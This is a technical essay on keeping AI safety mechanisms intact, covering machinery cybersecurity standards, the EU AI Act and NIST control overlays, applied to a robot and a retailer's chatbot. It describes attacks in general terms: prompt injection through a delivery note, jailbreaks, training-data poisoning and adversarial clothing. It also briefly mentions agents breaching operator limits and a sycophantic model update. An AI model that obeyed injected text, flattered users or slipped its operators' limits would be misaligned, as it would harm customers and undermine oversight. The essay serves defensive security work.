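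CENELEC treats the two routes as equally acceptable, but connecting the robot to the internet moves it to the highest level under Approach A and leaves the listed levels unchanged under Approach B. A level designed for attackers with simple means seems low for a machine that anyone on the internet can try to reach, though the threat analysis in the secure development process may make up for some of this. A notified body or a buyer should therefore ask which route a manufacturer took before treating two certificates as equivalent.

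### Whether a vulnerability can create a new hazard

The draft's introduction states the premise that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". A hazard here is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy moving arm. Under this premise, an intruder who removes the arm's speed limit creates no new hazard, because the arm could already hit people and the manufacturer has already listed that danger. This keeps the work manageable, because safety engineers list the hazards first and the threat assessment only has to cover how someone could defeat the measures against them.

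This works well for a machine with one job, such as a drill, because an intruder can make it do little else. Suppose instead that the retailer's robot runs on a general-purpose AI model that follows spoken instructions and can handle any object on the shelves. The list of hazards for a packing robot would include blows, crushed fingers and falling tins. But an intruder who rewrote the model's standing instructions could make the robot pour two cleaning products into the same tub, producing a poisonous gas, even while its speed limit worked perfectly.

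A defender of the premise could reply that the products and the robot's ability to open them were there all along, so the vulnerability created no new hazard and the manufacturer's list was incomplete. That is correct by the definition of a hazard. But the manufacturer then has to list everything the robot could physically do, including things nobody would ever ask of it. No such list will be complete for a robot that can handle most objects. A threat assessment that starts from the list won't find the missing hazards, because it looks only at measures against known ones.

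The manufacturer can reduce the problem by assessing threats before the list is final. For each part of the robot, engineers would ask what the worst outcome would be if an intruder fully controlled it, and add any new outcome to the list. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, assuming that attackers would modify the model.

The rule that a self-evolving machine must keep to its defined task and movement space would help too, if it applies to this robot. A small separate controller can enforce the movement space by comparing the arm's position with a stored boundary, and engineers could verify its program completely. The task is much harder to enforce, since the robot can pour out a bottle without leaving its permitted space. It may be more reliable to fit a gripper that can't unscrew a cap, or to store the two products out of the robot's reach, because an intruder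 can't change either by editing software.

### Whether malicious attempts have a probability

The draft also assumes that nobody can predict the probability that someone will try to exploit a particular vulnerability, so the likelihood of becoming a target "shall not be relevant for the threat assessment". This conflicts with ordinary safety engineering, which combines the severity of harm with its probability. The regulation requires the Commission to combine the two when it decides which machines belong in Annex I, and calling a malicious attempt "reasonably foreseeable" also implies some judgement of likelihood.

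The levels in the draft aren't fully consistent with the premise either, because the description of level 2 refers to an attack with "a reasonable likelihood of occurring". CENELEC suggests basing the level on attack potential, which combines the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure.

One way to make sense of this is to separate two quantities. If λ is the number of serious attempts per year and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks per year is

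λ × *p*.

Engineers can study *p* by examining the locks, logins and signatures, but λ depends on other people's plans. The draft seems to rule out estimating λ while grading machines by something close to *p*, although exposure affects both.

There are good reasons to leave λ out. A manufacturer doesn't know who will buy the robot, and machines often last 20 years or more, as IBF Solutions points out. Past attacks also don't reliably predict future ones, because one published flaw can turn an obscure product into a popular target within days. The drawback is that equally exposed machines that could cause the same injury get the same level whether they are in a village sawmill or a chemical plant, although the plant is far more likely to attract a capable attacker.

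People who model attackers probabilistically don't need an exact attack rate. Insurers have to estimate how often attacks happen in order to price cover, and a rough range can be enough for a design decision too. Suppose a control costs €2,000 a year and lowers *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 50% to 10%. If a successful attack would do €4 million of harm, the control reduces the average harm per attempt by €1.6 million, so it pays for itself if attempts happen more often than once in 800 years. A manufacturer would make the same decision whether it expected an attempt every five years or every fifty. For a control that costs €100,000 a year, the break-even point is once in 16 years, so disagreement about the attempt rate λ could change the decision.

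Unlike random faults, attackers also choose where to attack. If an attempt succeeded 2% of the time through the robot's service port and 20% of the time through its remote link, attackers who picked a route at random would succeed in 11% of attempts, but informed attackers would use the remote link and succeed in 20%. Halving the success rate at the remote link would then halve the danger, but doing so at the service port would achieve nothing. Game-theoretic models account for this by treating the attacker's choice as a response to the defences.

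Even a good estimate of how often attacks succeed would not behave like a hardware failure rate. If 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a dangerous random fault, the manufacturer should expect about one such fault a year. If the robots instead share a software flaw, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone exploits it in all of them at once, the average number of failures is the same, but in almost every year there are none, and in the rare year of an attack all 10,000 robots fail together. The worked example for safety controllers, which put a frequency on unauthorised changes, is therefore better for comparing inspection intervals than for predicting how often an attack will succeed.

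The draft's approach suits a manufacturer, which has to protect a robot for unknown buyers and can do so without guessing who might attack them. The owner of a particular plant knows more about who might attack it and what a stoppage would cost. The owner can therefore use a range for λ in the safety case and show whether the conclusion still holds at the highest value.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

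Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers also need measures against attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

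Article 15 is broader than point 1.1.9 in that it also covers systems that can do harm without moving, such as software that ranks job applicants. But its wording on unauthorised third parties fits an intruder better than an employee with a valid login. Point 1.1.9 covers accidental changes as well as deliberate ones.

The high-risk rules, including Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

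Under the same law, most of these rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German occupational safety body, describes the change as a late and long-contested amendment. Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis from a French body concerned with occupational risks, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes and how well it adapts the requirements to machines.

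For about 18 months from January 2027, a robot with a learned safety function will therefore have to meet points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 without the AI-specific requirements. During that time, the controls in the draft standard would not catch some attacks on AI. If someone poisons the training data of the network that recognises people, the flaw is already in the weights when the manufacturer approves and signs them. Every later integrity check will pass because the robot is running the approved version. The draft covers the development of a machine but excludes external systems and services, so a cloud training service might be outside its scope.

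A patterned jacket that makes the network fail to detect its wearer is even less of a configuration problem, because nobody has changed the robot. The manufacturer could test the network against such patterns, or keep the laser scanner, which measures distance and doesn't need to recognise objects.

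## The NIST control catalogue applied to AI systems

The European machinery rules don't cover the retailer's customer assistant, because it has no moving parts. The retailer can instead use a general catalogue of security controls to protect the assistant's prompt, filter and tool list. The best-known catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53. US federal agencies must use it, and many other organisations have adopted it voluntarily.

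### How the catalogue works

The catalogue has 20 families of controls, each with a two-letter code. Most of the controls that protect a safety mechanism belong to four families: Access Control (AC), Audit and Accountability (AU), Configuration Management (CM), and System and Information Integrity (SI). Each control has a number within its family, and many have optional enhancements with a further number in brackets. For example, CM-3 requires an organisation to review proposed changes to a system and approve or reject them. CM-3(1) adds software that blocks a change until the organisation approves it.

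NIST wrote the controls to apply to any technology, and many of them leave details for the organisation to set. AU-6, for example, requires an organisation to review its logs, but the organisation decides how often and what to look for.

Few systems need every control, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are selections of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or use. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay's writers can select and modify controls, add guidance and set values the catalogue leaves open.

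### The overlays for AI

NIST began adapting the catalogue to AI with a concept paper in August 2025 (NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*). In an annotated outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) proposed five volumes. IR 8605 would explain the method. IR 8605A would cover predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, and IR 8605B would cover generative AI, which includes the retailer's assistant. IR 8605C would be for AI developers, and IR 8605D would cover agents.

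In the overlays, NIST assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, which may be too little for some safety mechanisms. Under the US government's definitions, a moderate impact can include significant harm to people, but death and life-threatening injury count as high impact. An assistant that could tell a customer how to make a poisonous gas might therefore need the high baseline. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

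NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources. In early December 2026, the project's web page still listed the January outline as the latest draft. The outline gives AI guidance for 11 controls and enhancements, including AC-6, CM-2 and CM-4, and lists 48 more as candidates. AC-3, CM-3, CM-5, CM-6, AU-2, AU-6, SI-7 and SI-17 are still candidates, so the retailer has to work out from their general wording how they apply to AI.

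An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and in October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. In the catalogue, SI is the code for System and Information Integrity, so an "SI control" could now mean a control from that family or any control for an AI system. SI followed by a number always refers to the family. SI-7, for example, applies to payroll systems as well as chatbots.

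### Controls that prevent a harmful change

AC-3 requires a system to enforce the permissions the organisation has approved. The retailer's settings page would have to stop an unauthorised employee from saving a new filter threshold. In an AI system, programs also need permissions, so the retailer has to decide what its employees, the assistant, the coding agent and the supplier's update program may each change.

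AC-6 requires least privilege. In the outline, NIST applies it to AI agents and other programs as well as people, and suggests giving training, operation and monitoring programs separate identities. NIST also expects their access rights to change over the life of a model. For example, a program that trains the assistant needs to write new weights, but the program that runs it only needs to read them.

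Enhancement AC-6(8) addresses a weakness common in AI tools by preventing chosen software from running with more rights than the person using it. If the order look-up can open every customer's record, anyone who persuades the assistant to look up a stranger's order can gain access to that record. Under AC-6(8), the tool would run with the rights of the logged-in customer, so it could not open the stranger's record whatever the assistant requested.

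CM-3 governs how changes are approved, and CM-5 restricts who can make them. The retailer needs both, because staff can bypass an approval rule if they have another way to change the live prompt, as happened at xAI in May 2025. Administrator-enforced settings for coding agents are one way to apply CM-5.

Under the basic text of CM-3, the person who proposes a change can also approve it. CM-5(4) requires two qualified people to approve and carry out each change it covers, but it isn't among the candidates for the first AI overlay. NIST warns of the risk in requiring two people's approval where public safety depends on an immediate response. The retailer could reduce this risk by requiring two people to raise the filter's threshold but letting one person lower it or switch the assistant off.

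CM-6 requires the most restrictive settings that still allow the system to do its work. For a network port, that usually means "closed", but a filter is harder to set. A threshold of 0.3 might block instructions for mixing two cleaning products but also block a warning against mixing them, which would leave customers less safe. Published checklists list secure settings for operating systems, but the retailer has to find its filter threshold by testing it on both warnings and instructions.

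CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it. For predictive AI, NIST notes that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it extends the analysis to that behaviour and to overall risk. That makes CM-4 the control closest to the retailer's safety case. A reviewer of a new prompt would have to consider what the assistant will say as well as whether the change exposes data.

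CM-2(6) requires a separate baseline for test environments, and its guidance recommends making the test configuration as similar as practicable to the live one so that test results apply to both. CM-4(2) requires the organisation to verify after a change that the affected controls still work.

The retailer might therefore repeat its test of 2,000 hostile questions, in which two dangerous replies got through, after the supplier releases a new model version. But a test this small can miss a real decline in safety even when staff follow the procedure. Suppose the old version's true rate was one in 1,000, and staff investigate if five or more dangerous replies get through, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the rate hadn't changed. If the new version doubles the rate, the test has only a 37% chance of triggering an investigation. With 20,000 questions and an investigation at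 29 or more dangerous replies, the chance rises to about 97%.

### Controls that detect one

CM-2 requires a record of the system's approved state, without which staff can't recognise an unapproved change. For predictive AI, NIST would include in that record the machine-learning software, data pipelines, model configuration and "dynamic models", meaning models that change in use. In one of the outline's examples, a company uses AI to screen job applicants and updates the model after interviews and hires. A fixed copy of the weights would soon be out of date, so the company would have to record each new version, the data used to produce it and the approved procedure for updating.

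SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to chosen software and information. The general text allows simple checksums, which an intruder can recalculate. The retailer should therefore add SI-7(6), which requires cryptographic protection such as a digital signature. For a model on the retailer's own server, checking the weights file would reveal any alteration to the file, but not which weights the server had loaded into memory. Memory is where the Triton malware hid its changes. If a supplier runs the model, the retailer can't check the weights at all.

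SI-6 helps to fill this gap by requiring an organisation to verify, at set times or on command, that security functions work correctly. Every hour, the retailer could send the filter a reply that it should block. If the reply gets through, something is wrong, whether an intruder changed the threshold, an update broke the filter or a supplier replaced it. SI-7 would catch an alteration that this test misses, so the two controls work best together.

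AU-2 requires the organisation to choose which events the system logs. AU-3 sets out what each record must contain, including the time, the outcome and the identity of anyone involved. This is stricter than the draft European machinery standard, which doesn't require the log to name the person. The retailer would log changes to the assistant's prompt, tools and threshold. It would also log every new model version and safety sheet, because these can alter the advice without anyone opening the settings page.

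AU-6 requires someone to review the logs and report anything unusual. AC-5, on separation of duties, recommends that the people who manage access rights should not also manage the logs. Otherwise one administrator could make a change and delete the record of it.

AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails. Its examples of failure include software errors and full storage, so an organisation might not treat deliberately turning off a log through a setting as a failure. At Anthropic, the setting that disabled the biological filters also stopped the records that would have shown they were off. A safer design sends a test event every few minutes and raises an alarm if no record of it arrives.

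### Controls that restore a safe state

CM-2(3) requires the organisation to keep earlier configurations so that it can restore them. The retailer can easily keep old prompts and thresholds, but it can go back to an old model only if the supplier still offers it. Under SI-7(5), the system responds automatically to a failed integrity check by shutting down, restarting or reversing the change.

Under SI-14, an organization replaces chosen components with fresh copies at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. If the retailer restarted the assistant from a protected copy every hour, an alteration to the running system would last an hour at most, but one made to the protected copy would return after every restart. The January outline does not include SI-14 among its candidates.

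SI-17 requires fail-safe procedures for failures that the organisation has listed in advance. NIST's examples of responses include alerting an operator, restoring settings, shutting down and doing nothing. The retailer has to specify which response to use, because if the filter stops responding and the software does nothing, replies might go out unfiltered. Its procedure could hold the reply and pass the conversation to an employee.

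An AI model can also fail without producing an error, by giving a dangerous answer as promptly and fluently as a good one. The list of failures for SI-17 therefore has to include warnings from monitors as well as breakdowns. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers related advice, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices include securing the monitors, shutting down undesired activity, and verifying that the agent is contained before letting it resume. If an agent acting without instructions seriously breaches an operator's limits, the document calls this an "SI control incident", a term unrelated to the SI family of controls.

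### The controls for the customer assistant

The table assigns controls to the parts of the assistant that someone could change. AC-4(28) requires messages to pass through a single sequence of filters that none can bypass. NIST wrote it for transfers between networks with different security rules, but it also fits the case of the mobile app, which sends replies around the retailer's filter. SR-4(3), from the supply chain family, requires checks that anything received from a supplier is genuine and unaltered.

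| Configuration item | Safety claim at stake | Prevent | Detect | Restore | Evidence for the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Advice stays within the safety sheets | CM-3, CM-5 | SI-7 | CM-2(3) | The approved text matches everything sent to the model ahead of the customer's message |
| Filter threshold | Dangerous advice almost never reaches a customer | AC-3, CM-5(4), CM-6 | SI-6, SI-7 | SI-7(5) | One employee tried to save 0.95 alone and failed |
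| Routing of replies | The filter checks every reply | AC-4(28) | AU-6 | SI-17 | The number of replies sent equals the number filtered, on the website and in the app |
| Tool list | The assistant can't pay out money | AC-6, CM-5 | AU-6, SI-7 | CM-2(3) | The system rejected a test call to a refund tool |
| Rights of the order look-up | Customers can see only their own orders | AC-6(8) | AU-6 | CM-2(3) | A test customer could not open another's order |
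| Model version | The test results describe the model in use | CM-4 | SI-6 | CM-2(3), if the supplier keeps old versions | Results of the hostile questions for this version |
| Safety sheets | Advice comes from genuine sheets | SR-4(3) | SI-7(6) | CM-2(3) | Each sheet has a valid signature from its manufacturer |
| Logs and alerts | Staff notice harmful changes in time | AC-5 | AU-5 | SI-17 | In a drill, an administrator turned off a log and the alarm sounded |

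Most of the evidence is test results. A written policy that only two managers may change the threshold shows the retailer's intent, but the retailer also needs evidence that the system enforces it, such as a failed attempt by an ordinary employee. The retailer would have to repeat these tests after any change that might affect the results.

Some rows matter less than others. Even with a weak control on the tool list, the retailer would be safe from improper refunds if the payment system rejected every request from the assistant. Removing a dangerous connection can make it unnecessary to guard the setting that enables it.

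### Complying with a control and being safe

An organisation can comply with the catalogue and still be badly protected, partly because the catalogue leaves some values for the organisation to set. A company that sets its log review to "once a year" has met the wording of AU-6. The January outline fills in only one of these values, the frequency of vulnerability scans under RA-5. It specifies scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, but still leaves the regular interval to the organisation.

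The retailer can decide how often to check the threshold by estimating the harm a change would cause. Suppose a changed threshold would let through three dangerous replies a day. With a daily check, a change would last half a day on average and let through 1.5 dangerous replies. An automatic check every five minutes would cut the average to two and a half minutes, or about one dangerous reply for every 190 such changes. The catalogue permits either interval, but only the second supports a claim that dangerous advice almost never reaches a customer. This calculation assumes that the check detects every change and resets the threshold at once. If it only sends an email, the change lasts until someone reads the email and resets the threshold, however often the check runs.

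These controls also preserve mistakes in an approved configuration. If 0.7 was a poor choice of threshold, CM-3, CM-5 and SI-7 will keep it at 0.7. They would have protected OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in the same way. The safety case therefore has to justify the approved settings before it can rely on controls that preserve them.

### What RAND and ETSI add

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* organises its advice by lifecycle stage (design, development, deployment and operation). It lists 15 families of controls, 11 of which apply at every stage. These include access control, logging, change management and the integrity of models, so RAND and NIST largely agree on what a safety mechanism needs. RAND gives testing and output checks more prominence than NIST does, making "evaluation, red-teaming, and safety testing" and "output monitoring and safety checks" separate families.

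RAND also ranks the controls within each stage by how much risk they could reduce, using published lists of AI threats. This would help a small company that can't afford every control, although RAND cautions that each organisation's risks may differ. The ranking is a starting point and doesn't measure how well any control worked.

The tables in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* turn some general principles into specific instructions. One control limits who can start or modify a model's training, which protects the weights before training is complete. Another requires unalterable backups, especially of logs. Many of the other entries are meant to prevent data theft or disclosure, which matters less for the retailer's filter than for a frontier developer's weights.

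ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard from a telecommunications standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Like RAND's guide, it follows the system's life cycle, and it continues to the secure disposal of data and models. It covers the changes that caused trouble at xAI more explicitly than SP 800-53 does, because it calls for developers to log changes to system prompts and other model configuration. Developers who share a model's components must also publish cryptographic hashes so that recipients can check that nobody has altered the components.

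### Harm to people outside the system

NIST designed the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. A stolen customer record is a loss of confidentiality, an altered prompt is a loss of integrity, and a crashed assistant is a loss of availability. If a customer persuades the assistant to explain how to make a poisonous gas and then uses the gas on a neighbour, the retailer may have lost none of the three, because its records are still private, its settings are unaltered and its website is working.

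The catalogue's definitions of low, moderate and high impact take injuries into account, but only those that result from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The planned volume for developers may go further, because NIST hopes to connect its controls to draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) also treats harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as AI incidents, alongside cyberattacks.

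One argument for keeping the security catalogue narrow is that the engineers who manage passwords and signatures may know nothing about toxic gases, so a chemist is better placed to decide what the assistant should refuse to explain. Safety specialists would decide which settings are safe, and security specialists would keep them that way. This division of labour works only if the security team knows which settings are critical to safety. NIST describes the overlays as a starting point and doesn't require anyone to use them, so the retailer can add a list of these settings.

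### Attacks through inputs alone

Someone can also defeat a safety mechanism without changing the configuration. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer it would normally refuse to give. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as the delivery note on an order. The assistant would pass every integrity check during either attack, because its prompt, weights and threshold are still as the retailer approved them.

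In its claim about dangerous advice, the retailer assumed that its testers pushed harder than customers would. A determined attacker can make that assumption false. If one hostile question in 1,000 gets a dangerous reply, and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 1,000 questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A limit of 20 questions a day lowers the daily chance to 2%, provided the attacker can't open more accounts. Access control for users therefore helps somewhat even when configuration controls do not.

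The outline suggests that predictive AI systems should check incoming data for commands, as other software checks for attacks on databases. Database commands have a fixed grammar that a program can recognise, but an instruction to a language model can be any sentence in any language. "Please ignore the previous advice" might come from an attacker or from a customer who has changed their mind. A filter has to classify text by its meaning, so it will sometimes be wrong.

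*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, proves that no set of guardrails, meaning filters, trained refusals and similar safeguards, is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any system for checking mathematical proofs leaves some truths unprovable. Guardrails can still differ in strength, and one that fails on one prompt in a billion is far more useful than one that fails on one in ten.

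Some claims still hold under such attacks because they don't depend on the model's judgement. Whatever an attacker writes in a delivery note, the assistant can't issue a refund without a refund tool, and an order look-up that runs with the customer's own rights can't open another customer's record. The controls that enforce these limits, AC-6 and CM-5, therefore protect better against prompt injection than those that protect the wording of the system prompt. They don't help with harmful advice, because the assistant is meant to give advice.

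*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life. The January outline links its controls to the 2025 taxonomy of the same name. The new draft concentrates on attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). Any overlay for agents will have to account for the attacks the draft adds.

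In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented a proof based on Gödel's reasoning to support continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Continuous updating makes change control harder, since staff may need to block a new jailbreak as urgently as OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt. CM-3 lets each organisation decide which types of change need formal approval. The retailer could let any engineer on duty add a blocked phrase immediately, with a review the next working day, but require a second person's approval to remove one.
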